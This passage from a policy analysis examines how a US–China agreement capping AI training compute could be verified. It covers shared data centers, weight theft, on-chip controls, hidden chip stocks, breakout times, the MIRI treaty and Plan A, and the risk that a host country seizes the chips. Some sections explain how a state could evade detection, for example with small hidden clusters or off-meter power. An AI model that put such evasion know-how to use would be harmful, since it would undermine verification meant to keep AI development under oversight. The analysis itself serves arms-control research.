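With separate halls, each state could have the right to wipe only its own machines. This solves most of the problem, but it doesn't help with the checking machines, which hold secrets from both sides, or with a shared cluster or jointly owned model.

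A pooled center could keep backups elsewhere. Once a day it would encrypt the model's five-terabyte saved state with both keys and send a copy to each country, which would take about 67 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Neither country could read its copy without the other's agreement, but together they could restore the model after a wipe. An unjustified wipe would therefore set training back by about a day, plus the time to restart.

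This seems the best compromise, but each state would store an encrypted copy of the other's model for years and could decrypt it if it ever stole the second key. Wiping the center would not remove that copy.

### Whether the weights are safer at home

Supporters of a shared center can reply that weights are already at risk in national facilities, but the evidence is mixed. Harris and Harris cite company insiders who said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though this proves little because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to announce a theft. The insiders' claims are also weak evidence because they are anonymous, and OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its own security appeared outdated.

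Even if national sites are insecure, also storing the weights at a second insecure site raises the risk of theft. If each site independently has a 10 percent chance of theft a year, a model stored at both has a 19 percent chance of being stolen. Pointing out that national sites are insecure therefore answers the concern about theft only if the model is stored solely at the shared center, which would also mean running it there for users.

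How much a thief would gain also matters. In July 2026 AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models did about as well on a set of narrow hacking tasks as closed models released four or five months earlier. IAPS puts China's overall lag at seven to eight months. Part of a model's ability can also leak without theft of its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six. China rejects such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

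By these estimates, stealing an American model today would save a Chinese developer less than a year. An agreement would make a stolen model more valuable, because nobody could legally train one with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at home. A thief who took the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model from the shared center would have one it could never lawfully build. Poor security at home is a good reason to doubt that models are safer there, but it does not make the shared center safe enough for a model this valuable.

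### The exposure of a checking center

A neutral checking center faces the same four dangers on a much smaller scale. The table compares the center that checked a two-week run with the shared center in the 145-day example.

| | Neutral checking center | Shared training center |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the building | About 100 | 100,000 |
| Time the weights are there | Until the check ends | The whole run, and perhaps for years afterwards |
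| What a saboteur could do | Falsify a test result | Alter the model itself |
| Use of the Verifier's secret tests | Possibly once per model | Many times per model |
| Cost of replacing the chips | About $3 million | About $3 billion |

The checking center's greatest weakness is its vulnerability to theft. Each saved state that the Prover sends contains all the model's weights at that moment, and the last one is the finished model. A thief needs only one saved state, so a center with 100 chips can lose as valuable a secret as a center with 100,000 can.

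But the smaller center is much easier to defend. With eight chips to a server, it needs about 13 servers, which fit in one room. Harack and colleagues think a center used only for checking, including its staff and tools, could be largely or entirely air-gapped. If an attack destroyed the room, the Prover would still have its model at home and could repeat the check elsewhere. Two rivals might accept much weaker security for such a room than they would demand for a training center. For the most sensitive models, they could put the checking room on the Prover's premises, so no saved state has to leave the site.

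### Military models

Neither government is likely to train a model on classified data in a building that its rival helps to guard. Exempting military models altogether would be the simplest way to get an agreement, but a state could then call any large training run military and refuse inspection. A model's purpose is also a poor guide to what it can do. Mythos found weaknesses in classified government systems even though a private company developed it.

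A limit based on the amount of computing used in training would be harder to evade. No state could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP outside the shared center, whatever the model was for. But a state's armed forces could still take an approved model home and adapt it in secret. Further training on classified data with 10²⁵ FLOP would use 2 percent as much computing as the original run and stay well below the cap. The rival would know how powerful the original model was, but not how the further training had changed it.

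The agreement would also have to limit the total number of exempt chips across all secret sites, not just the size of each site, because ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each could together reach the cap in about 290 days.

Harack and colleagues' speculative plan for data centers in shipping containers could help with the counting. Inspectors from both states would examine each container before its owner moved it to a secret location, and sensors would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. If a container stopped reporting for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection. But the timing of sensor readings could help a rival work out where the container is, and if a chip broke, the owner would have to either take the container back to the inspectors or permanently lose that capacity.

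With such an exemption, a cap on very large training runs would still have some effect, because the most powerful starting models would all come from a building that both states monitor. But a ban on dangerous abilities would have almost none, since an army could add many of them later with little computing power and no outside tests. Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. Two governments that wanted to control those weapons would need a separate, probably weaker treaty.

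## What still depends on chips and on finding hidden compute

A shared data center can replace many of the verification features that researchers want to build into AI chips, but only for the chips inside it. Verifying chips elsewhere still requires built-in features or inspectors who know where the chips are. The data center's value therefore depends partly on how many chips a state could keep out of it.

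### Six chip functions compared

On-chip mechanisms could serve six main purposes: identifying and counting chips, showing where they are, recording their work, limiting how many can work together, proving which code they ran, and granting or withdrawing permission to run.

Identity and location are the easiest properties to verify without on-chip mechanisms. Once inspectors have matched a chip to the register and sealed it in a rack, they know what and where it is as long as the seals stay intact and the cameras keep working. Chips kept elsewhere would have to report their own location. Draft legislation from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would require location verification in exported AI chips within a year of enactment, to help catch smugglers. It would not cover chips that had already left the country.

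*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would help verify how a cluster is connected and, if regulators authorized it, cap the number of chips that can join. In a data center, inspectors can get the same result by restricting the cables between groups of chips, and cables are easier to check than a chip's internal software. But a stolen chip can be plugged into any network, whereas a limit built into the chip would still apply.

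Records of work and proof of which code ran are harder to replace. A recorder on a cable captures what passes between chips but not what happens inside them, so the states also have to re-run samples of the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a middle option between on-chip verification and a neutral data center. A separate processor would sit with the AI chip in a secure enclosure, where it could log work, form encrypted clusters and count FLOP across several chips. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some versions of this to existing chips, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

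A data center's power switch can shut down only the machines inside it. On-chip permission can also stop chips elsewhere, depending on its form. An owner can block a stop command by disconnecting the chip from the network. A license that expires would still stop a disconnected chip, even one that inspectors have never seen, unless the owner could forge a renewal.

In the table, "replaced" means the states could do without the chip feature, and "eased" means they would rely on it less. The ratings are inferences from the designs and assume that inspectors keep their access.

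| Chip function | Inspected national site | Neutral checking center | Shared center with national halls | Shared center under one body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and counting | Replaced | Untouched | Replaced | Replaced |
| Proof of location | Replaced | Untouched | Replaced | Replaced |
| Records of work | Eased | Eased | Eased | Replaced |
| Limits on connecting chips | Replaced | Untouched | Replaced | Replaced |
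| Proof of which code ran | Untouched | Eased | Eased | Eased |
| Permission and shutdown | Eased | Untouched | Replaced | Replaced |
| All six, for chips kept elsewhere | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

Inspectors at a national site make shutdown easier but can't guarantee it, because the Prover's police could remove them and turn the power back on. The checking center does the least to replace on-chip verification, since it never controls the national chips. States that chose it would still need inspectors or chip features at home to count the chips and shut them down.

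The checking center may also depend on chip security, because in Harack and colleagues' scheme its machines use confidential computing. This concentrates the risk in a few chips, since an attacker who defeated their protection could falsify all of the center's verdicts. The design with three clusters from separate supply chains would avoid this dependence, but it has not been built yet.

### Tracing chips from the factory

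Hidden chips, the last row of the table, are the hardest problem for an agreement, because a state that wanted to cheat would keep its chips out of inspected buildings. Auditors would probably start looking for them in production records. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Auditors could take the number of chips that left its factories, then subtract those they found in declared data centers and those that owners could prove they had scrapped. The remainder would be the largest stock that anyone could have hidden.

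Suppose the factories had shipped one million H100-equivalents, inspectors had found 980,000, and owners had proved that another 5,000 had been scrapped. The missing 15,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months, even though the records would account for 98.5 percent of the chips.

Auditors also can't learn much from production records about who ends up with a chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If this is true, TSMC could have counted every chip correctly and still been wrong about who the customer was. Auditors would therefore need purchase records and a rule that owners report every resale.

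Some of this tracking already exists for American exports. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers in January 2026 to check their customers' identities, much as banks do, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must also certify the physical security of their customers' customers and let an outside laboratory confirm the chips' speed.

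Smuggling gives the best available measure of how well tracking works. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a model that extrapolates from known cases. The range matters more than the median, because 10,000 chips would be a minor problem, while several hundred thousand would be enough to fill several frontier data centers.

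Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, public evidence had revealed less than half of the smuggled chips.

Tracking chips should work better under an agreement. Smugglers have evaded American export controls, but China had no reason to enforce those. Under an agreement, both governments would order companies to open their records. Intelligence agencies also have information that never appears in indictments. Chips already in China are harder to track, because their paperwork may be false and American inspectors would suspect the Chinese government, which is best placed to trace them, of hiding them.

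### Satellites and electricity

If records don't reveal hidden chips, investigators can look for the data center that houses them. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists the usual signs of a large data center: a wide, flat, pale roof, rows of identical backup generators, cooling equipment with visible fans, and an electrical substation. A building of the same size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is more likely a warehouse. Most of these features are visible in satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel or finer.

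Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so watching a known site is cheap. Photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million at the lowest price. Governments have their own satellites, and would narrow the search to places with enough electricity.

The study tests the method on a data center in the United Arab Emirates and on the first Colossus site in Memphis. At both sites, satellite images showed differences between what the companies had announced and what was happening on the ground. This is useful evidence that satellites can check a declaration, but weaker evidence that they can find a secret site, since the owners had publicized both data centers.

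The main limitation of satellite searches is that they may miss small sites. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings and lack the usual signs of a data center. At the efficiency of the sites in Abilene and Horinger, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need between 8 and 21 megawatts, or roughly 10 to 30 with cooling. A cluster large enough to reach the cap within a year could therefore be too small for this kind of search. Satellite images also don't show the chips, so even a suspicious building might hold ordinary servers.

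Electricity records could help find smaller sites. A warehouse that draws 20 megawatts day and night would be unusual, and the utility company would notice it. But in a secret national project, the state could tell the utility to keep quiet, or place the cluster beside a power plant or dam and take the electricity before it reached a public meter. A former factory would also be good cover, because it already has a large power connection and a history of heavy use.

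### People who know about the project

A secret cluster needs builders, engineers and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose finding such clusters through programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. None of these needs much new technology, so they could start long before new chips arrived, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

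The chance that a whistleblower exposes a hidden site depends mainly on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose 100 people know about a site with 10,000 chips, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 10 percent. If a state ran 30 such sites with 3,000 people in total, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. A government would choose reliable people and punish those who talked, so the true reporting rate could be far lower. Large projects are still more likely to leak than small ones, so a careful cheater has reason to prefer small clusters, which are also the hardest to detect by satellite.

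Interviews could turn up contradictions between colleagues' accounts, though staff can rehearse their answers. Better lie detectors would help, but a government could easily abuse them. Intelligence agencies can act without the other state's permission, but their evidence is harder to use in a dispute because showing it may expose the source. An agreement could partly solve this by allowing short-notice inspections of any suspected site. The accuser would only have to name the site, and inspectors would see what was there.

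### How fast a hidden cluster could work

Breakout means leaving or secretly breaking an agreement and using the remaining compute for a forbidden run. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

The hidden stock could be larger than that. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes Plan A, an agreement in which the United States and China would locate almost all existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who did some of the writing for *AI 2040*, reports the planners' estimate that the two states could find 98.5 percent of them. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives about 99 percent as the share of AI compute in large data centers that owners could declare. The two quantities differ because a state might not declare every site it could. Both figures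 are forecasts about an agreement that does not exist, and no search has tested them.

If 1.5 percent of 20 million chips went untracked, those 300,000 chips could in principle reach the cap in about 10 days. The newest count in the literature, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite from Epoch AI, is 20.2 million frontier chips. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, 1.5 percent of them is 303,000, which hardly changes the result.

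But the world total is probably the wrong starting point, because no single government would control every missing chip. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. It says this is roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a Chinese total of about two million. The table compares these cases, using the power needs of existing sites.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Power with cooling |
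|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One secret site | 290 days | 10 to 30 MW |
| 30,000 | 1.5% of China's estimated stock | 96 days | 30 to 90 MW |
| 303,000 | 1.5% of 20.2 million chips worldwide | 10 days | 300 to 900 MW |

The Chinese case looks more manageable, but that assumes investigators know the size of China's chip stock. For smuggled chips alone, the gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 40 times the 30,000 that would supposedly go undetected. A claim to have found 98.5 percent of the chips means little until investigators know the total about that precisely. That would require production and sales records that outside researchers do not have.

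The 10-day figure also leaves out the work of bringing the chips together. Some of the missing chips would be broken or exist only as bookkeeping errors, and others would be in small lots held by resellers, universities and companies in many countries. A state that wanted all 303,000 would have to buy or seize them, transport nearly 38,000 eight-chip servers and connect different chip models with very fast cables. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $9 billion. A single building holding them all would need about as much power as the world's largest data centers, and installation would take months. Dividing them among 30 sites would make the buildings easier to hide, but it would slow the training and involve many more people.

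A government that planned to cheat could divert a few large shipments of chips before the agreement began, while records were still poor, and install them together. So 10,000 to 30,000 chips in one or two places seems a more realistic danger than 300,000 scattered ones. The training run would take months instead of days, which would give investigators more time, but the site would be small enough for satellites to miss.

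Ordinary computers are a much smaller concern. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all phones and personal computers in the world. The largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips.

These times shorten as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, 10,000 hidden chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in about 32 days, and about 1,100 chips could do it in 290 days. A single discovery can also produce roughly two years of this progress at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing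 needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. A search that was thorough enough when the agreement began could therefore leave hidden clusters that become dangerous later, even if no more chips go missing.

### The MIRI agreement

Two detailed proposals leave the chips on national territory. The older is the 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than humans at everything. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is one hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap and would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

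Owners could keep no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one, so a group this size poses little danger by itself. The rule would let universities and small companies keep some hardware without inspectors.

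The low cap makes hidden chips a far more serious problem. Ten thousand of them would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days, and 100 could do it in 290 days. One hundred chips fit in a single room and use less power than a large supermarket might. This supports the MIRI researchers' argument that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. The researchers also reject voluntary declarations, since each power would assume the other was holding chips back. They would instead have intelligence and police agencies search for existing chips with every method described above, including inspections of suspected sites.

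Once the chips are in monitored sites, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are serving an existing model or training a new one. At first, inspectors would rely on continuous physical access. Meanwhile, the members would develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which could distinguish permitted from forbidden work more precisely and so allow more uses with fewer visits. Under this plan, inspected buildings let verification start before suitable chips exist, and they matter less as the chips improve.

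The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because the yearly threefold gain would otherwise undermine the FLOP limits. It argues that this is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. Restricting what scientists may study is a serious drawback, and research ideas are much easier to hide than chips.

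Another weakness is that a state leaving the agreement would still have its chips at home. According to the draft, dismantling the chips and the factories could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. The draft keeps them so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on early detection and a firm response by other states. Sanctions might be too slow against a state that needed only a few days for its run.

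### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, aims to slow AI development rather than stop it. Its scenario delays superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that the other country may audit. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Companies would keep training their own models under a limit on AI abilities that both governments would raise at the same pace.

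Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center. For an $8 billion site, that is $8 million to $80 million. Five years of inspections by a staff of 60 would cost about $150 million, more than the equipment for that site.

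The planners calculate that a covert project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is much longer than the ten-day breakout time above because that figure covers only one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while the planners estimate when a secret project could overtake open projects that have far more computing power and keep improving. Their scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by early 2029 and gives the covert project about 500,000. That cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in six days but would still be far behind the open projects.

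The answer therefore depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. A single successful hidden run would put the cheater ahead under a fixed cap, but under Plan A's rising limit such a run might soon be ordinary. A rising limit makes hidden chips less useful by letting everyone build more powerful models, which the MIRI researchers consider the greater danger. Plan A would also make AI research public, so a covert project could use the open projects' discoveries. The planners try to limit this by relying more on additional chips and less on new methods for progress.

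Plan A would eventually depend on chip features too. Astral Codex Ten explains that the chips in licensed data centers would run cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Until that software is ready, the data centers would have cruder kill switches. The AI Futures Project calls the resulting balance "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

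Software of this kind would fix the weakness of power switches at national sites, because a government could no longer protect its chips by expelling the inspectors. The software would have to stop any chip that lost contact, or the owner could avoid the halt by cutting the cable. Each government would have to trust that its rival could not use the halt for blackmail and that no hacker could trigger it. The same fears made license locks unattractive, and here they would apply to almost all of both countries' chips. The halt would not affect older chips that never received the software.

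Critics also doubt that the verification could be ready in time. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also disputes that the agreement would work without trust, because each side would have to accept the other's initial declaration of its chips. Each side could check that declaration against production records, but a false declaration would distort every later count of missing chips.

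## Ownership, host country and exit from the agreement

Under both the MIRI draft treaty and Plan A, a state that left the agreement would still have its chips at home. It might lose any chips it had moved to a shared data center. Who got those would depend on where the data center was and which side the host country took.

### Four kinds of control

Up to four parties can have some control over a data center: the owner of the chips, the operator of the site, the government whose law applies and the government whose forces could take the site. For example, an international organization might own chips that an American company runs in Switzerland, under a treaty that exempts the site from the jurisdiction of Swiss courts, though the Swiss army could still seize it.

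The owner can sell or move the chips, and bears the loss if someone takes them. The operator has more power day to day, because its engineers hold the passwords, make the repairs and can turn the machines off.

The operator's nationality also has legal consequences. Richardson and colleagues explain that a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies abroad. An American company that ran a center in Switzerland could therefore receive conflicting orders from two governments. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. American companies operate 18 percent of the foreign data center projects in the dataset, but 48 percent by investment value. These figures are rough because more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator.

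A treaty can limit the host's legal claims. International organizations and embassies usually have legal immunity, so local officials may not enter without permission and local courts may not order the seizure of property. Immunity matters even in a friendly country, because private creditors can use its courts. In 2012, investors that Argentina owed money persuaded a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine navy ship, which stayed in port for more than two months. Chips worth billions of dollars would attract people with claims against any of the members. A shared center would also need less common guarantees, such as a supply of electricity, visas for both states' inspectors and the right to import spare parts.

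A legal guarantee cannot physically prevent a host country from seizing the data center. Harack and colleagues compare a jointly guarded center to an embassy, which its own state normally defends, and warn that the host could still take it by force. Even without force, a host can control which people and equipment reach the building and can monitor the signals that leave it.

### What a state would lose by leaving

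Harack and colleagues see an advantage in this vulnerability. A state with some of its chips on neutral ground would lose some of its computing power if it left the agreement, so the chips serve as a pledge that it will stay.

Suppose states A and B have 100 units of computing capacity each and move 40 each to shared premises. Each then has 60 units at home, and the other 80 are in the shared center. If the agreement breaks down, the outcome depends on the host:

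| What happens to the 80 shared units | State A ends with | State B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| A hosts the center and seizes everything | 140 | 60 |
| Each state hosts the other's 40 and seizes them | 100 | 100 |
| A neutral host withholds everything | 60 | 60 |
| A neutral host sides with A and gives it everything | 140 | 60 |
| A neutral host returns each state's chips | 100 | 100 |
| A neutral host withholds A's chips and returns B's | 60 | 100 |

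If A hosts the center, only B has made a pledge. A could leave the agreement with 40 percent more computing power than it started with, so hosting gives it a reason to leave.

If each state hosts the other's chips, neither gains or loses by leaving the agreement and seizing the chips it hosts. The arrangement therefore prevents a sudden shift in power but gives the states little reason to stay in the agreement. In practice each state might lose a little by leaving, because it would end up with unfamiliar chips that it suspected of containing backdoors. If those chips were worth only half as much to their new owner, both states would end with 80.

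If a neutral host withholds everything when either side leaves, both sides suffer the same loss. That should deter a state that needs its 100 units to run its economy. It would do less to deter one that cares mainly about staying level with its rival, because 60 units each is the same balance as 100 each. It also discourages enforcement, because if B caught A cheating, B would lose 40 units by declaring the agreement over and might prefer to overlook the violation.

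The pledge works best when only the guilty state loses its chips, as in the last row, but then someone has to decide which state is guilty. This is easy if A expels the inspectors from its national data centers, and much harder if a training segment fails to re-run correctly and each side blames the other. The treaty could send such disputes to a tribunal and require the host to withhold all the chips until the tribunal rules. Both states would put heavy pressure on the host, though, and the host might not obey a ruling against the more powerful one.

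The host could also keep the chips. With 80 units, it would have more computing power than either A or B. Harack and colleagues think a neutral data center would give its host little if any diplomatic or military power, but they describe centers that only check compliance. A large training center would be valuable to the host, although the host would face two angry great powers and might lack the engineers to use it.

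These examples assume that the rivals have equal computing capacity. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent. Suppose A has 100 units and B has 20, the same ratio, and each moves 40 percent to a center in B. If B seized the center, both would immediately have 60 units. If each state instead contributed 8 units, a seizure by B would leave A with 92 and B with 28. But if a neutral host withheld everything, A would lose 8 percent of its capacity and B 40 percent, so B would have much more to lose by leaving.

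A pledge also shrinks over time relative to a state's total capacity. If A and B each add 50 units a year at home and nothing to the shared center, the 40 units fall from 40 percent of each state's capacity to 20 percent in two years. At that rate, a state that left could replace the chips it lost in less than ten months. It could also time its exit for just after it had taken a finished model home. The members would have to keep adding chips to the shared center for the pledge to hold its value.

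### Several hosts and locked chips

Spreading the chips over several countries limits what any one host can do. Suppose A and B each keep 60 units under their own control and place 10 in each of four neutral countries. If one host sides with A and lets it use all 20 units there, while the other three hosts withhold theirs, A ends with 80 units and B with 60. If a single host held all 80 shared units and sided with A, A would have 140 and B 60. Harack and colleagues add that using several countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to shut its site.

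More hosts also make it more likely that at least one will side with A. If each of four hosts has a 10 percent chance of doing so, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one does and a 0.01 percent chance that all four do. B would be trading a small risk of disaster for a larger risk of a tolerable loss. This holds only if the hosts decide independently, and four countries that all depended on A for their defense might all side with it.

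Spreading the chips would slow training as well. If the shared center's 100,000 H100-equivalents were split evenly among four countries and the states could not train efficiently across such distances, the 145-day run would take 580 days at any one site. Each site would also need its own inspectors, guards and power supply.

A gradual start offers some protection without that drawback. If each state first moved only 10 of its 100 units to a center in A, and A seized the center, A would have 110 units and B would have 90. B would also see how A behaved as host before risking more.

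Disabling the seized chips would make the choice of host less important. The right to wipe storage protects the models but leaves the chips usable, so the states would need locks that stop a chip from running without a license. In the example, if a share *d* of the 80 seized units stops working, A ends with 60 + 80(1 − *d*). If half of them stop working, A has 100, which is what it started with. Disabling half would return A to its starting level however many chips the two states moved, as long as they moved equal numbers. To remove A's advantage over B, the locks would have to stop every seized chip.

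Harack and colleagues think that someone could easily get around a simple lock on a rack or pod by rebuilding the machines, whereas a well-designed lock inside the chip might be extremely hard to defeat. But a shared center that relied on locks inside the chips would bring back one of the chip features it was meant to replace. Refusing to supply spare parts would be a poor substitute for a lock, because even if 4.5 percent of the chips failed each year, ten times the rate measured at the American supercomputing center, 87 percent would still work after three years.

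Who issues the licenses matters just as much. If each state licensed only its own chips, A could seize a center on its territory, unlock its own 40 units and end with 100 against B's 60. If every license needed both states' consent, A would have only its 60 after a seizure. But each state would again have to fear that its rival could switch off the center in normal times, and weigh that risk against the risk of seizure.

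### Nuclear precedents

The question of who should host dangerous technology arose soon after the first atomic bombs. In 1946 a report for the US government proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and nuclear plants. It recommended spreading the plants among countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, other states would have similar plants. The same reasoning applies when each state hosts the other's chips, so that a seizure leaves 100 against 100.

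Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. It would have let the authority's members punish violations without a veto, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and to ban and destroy the bombs first. The Baruch Plan failed largely because one side would have kept its advantage while the other submitted to inspection. Moving chips in equal steps avoids part of that problem but would not help if one state were far ahead at the start.

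Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for nuclear power plants, shows that states can separate ownership of equipment from access to its design. The British and Dutch governments and two German energy companies own Urenco. Urenco and the French company Orano each own half of the business that makes Urenco's centrifuges. Orano runs a plant in France with these machines, but it has to treat them as sealed boxes, without access to the secret designs. A shared center could let a state own and use a rival's chips on similar terms. Sealing is less reassuring for AI models, because someone who opened the box and copied a model's weights would have the finished product.

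Iran's experience with Eurodif, a European enrichment company, shows that a host country can withhold a plant's product from a foreign state that owns part of it. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10 percent and lent $1 billion toward the plant in France, in return for a share of the enriched uranium. After the revolution of 1979, Iran stopped its payments and later demanded uranium. The long dispute ended in 1991 with France repaying the loan. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any of the uranium.

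The IAEA has a stronger position at its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a reserve of enriched uranium for countries that cannot buy fuel elsewhere. The IAEA owns the uranium and decides who may have it, a Kazakh company stores it, and a 2015 agreement gives the agency legal immunity. But Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed transit agreements with Russia and China. A data center's host may similarly depend on its neighbors for electricity and internet cables, and those neighbors could cut the center off.

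### CERN, Estonia and the Gulf

CERN, the physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France, owns its accelerators and has legal immunity in both countries. Neither host can simply shut out a scientist it dislikes, but the member states can jointly end a partnership. In 2024 CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire because of the invasion of Ukraine, and about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes lost access. Russia had no vote because it was not a member. A state joining a shared data center would want a vote and a rule against excluding it without proof of a violation.

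Estonia has a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a set of servers in a data center that belongs to the Luxembourg government. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without permission, and its courts may not order a search or seizure. The arrangement shows that a host can grant such immunity to a foreign state's computers. But this is an easy case because the two countries are allies and the servers hold backup copies. Estonia would lose little if Luxembourg broke the agreement, whereas a state that lost 50,000 chips in a shared center would have no such backup.

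The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is much closer in size to a shared training center. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), G42, an Emirati company, owns and pays for the buildings, while American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle are expected to run the main AI systems. When Chavez wrote, the two governments had not settled how the United States would oversee the site. The expected export licenses would exclude Chinese technology and staff, so the campus would not be a neutral site that both the United States and China could inspect.

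A separate deal between Microsoft and G42 has more formal protection. It provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Arbitrators can award damages, but they cannot recover chips from a government that refuses to return them.

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025) suggests that the Gulf states might try to seize the chips if AI became important enough, while the United States could restrict exports if it thought they had broken their promises. Under the preliminary terms reported in 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American companies. After three years, the American companies would have 1.2 million chips there. The threat to stop deliveries would therefore weaken as chips accumulated, unless the host still depended on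 new models, repairs or military protection.

The UAE, for its part, has pledged to cut AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Each country would then have valuable assets on the other's territory, as A and B do when they host each other's chips.

So far the main threat has come from a third country. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which has hosted American forces. By September the UAE was planning to replace the single campus with a network of sites, some of them possibly underground and with air defenses, according to people who spoke to Reuters. G42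 said the work was going ahead as planned.

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts should come online in 2026 and that everything beyond the first phase is still only planned. It also warns that every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. A neutral host for American and Chinese chips would need to be trustworthy and able to defend them, which may rule out some small countries. If either the United States or China supplied the air defenses, its forces would be stationed next to the data center.

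### Proposals for joint AI development

Most proposals for joint AI development are meant for countries that already trust one another. The table compares four approaches by membership and control.

| Proposal | Members | Where the chips would be | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | The United States and its allies | In the United States | The US government, after consulting the others |
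| Bridge-power partnership | Countries other than the United States and China | A few core sites in member countries | Appointed managers, with oversight by the members |
| Research center modeled on CERN | Possibly rivals | In one or more host countries | A council of members |
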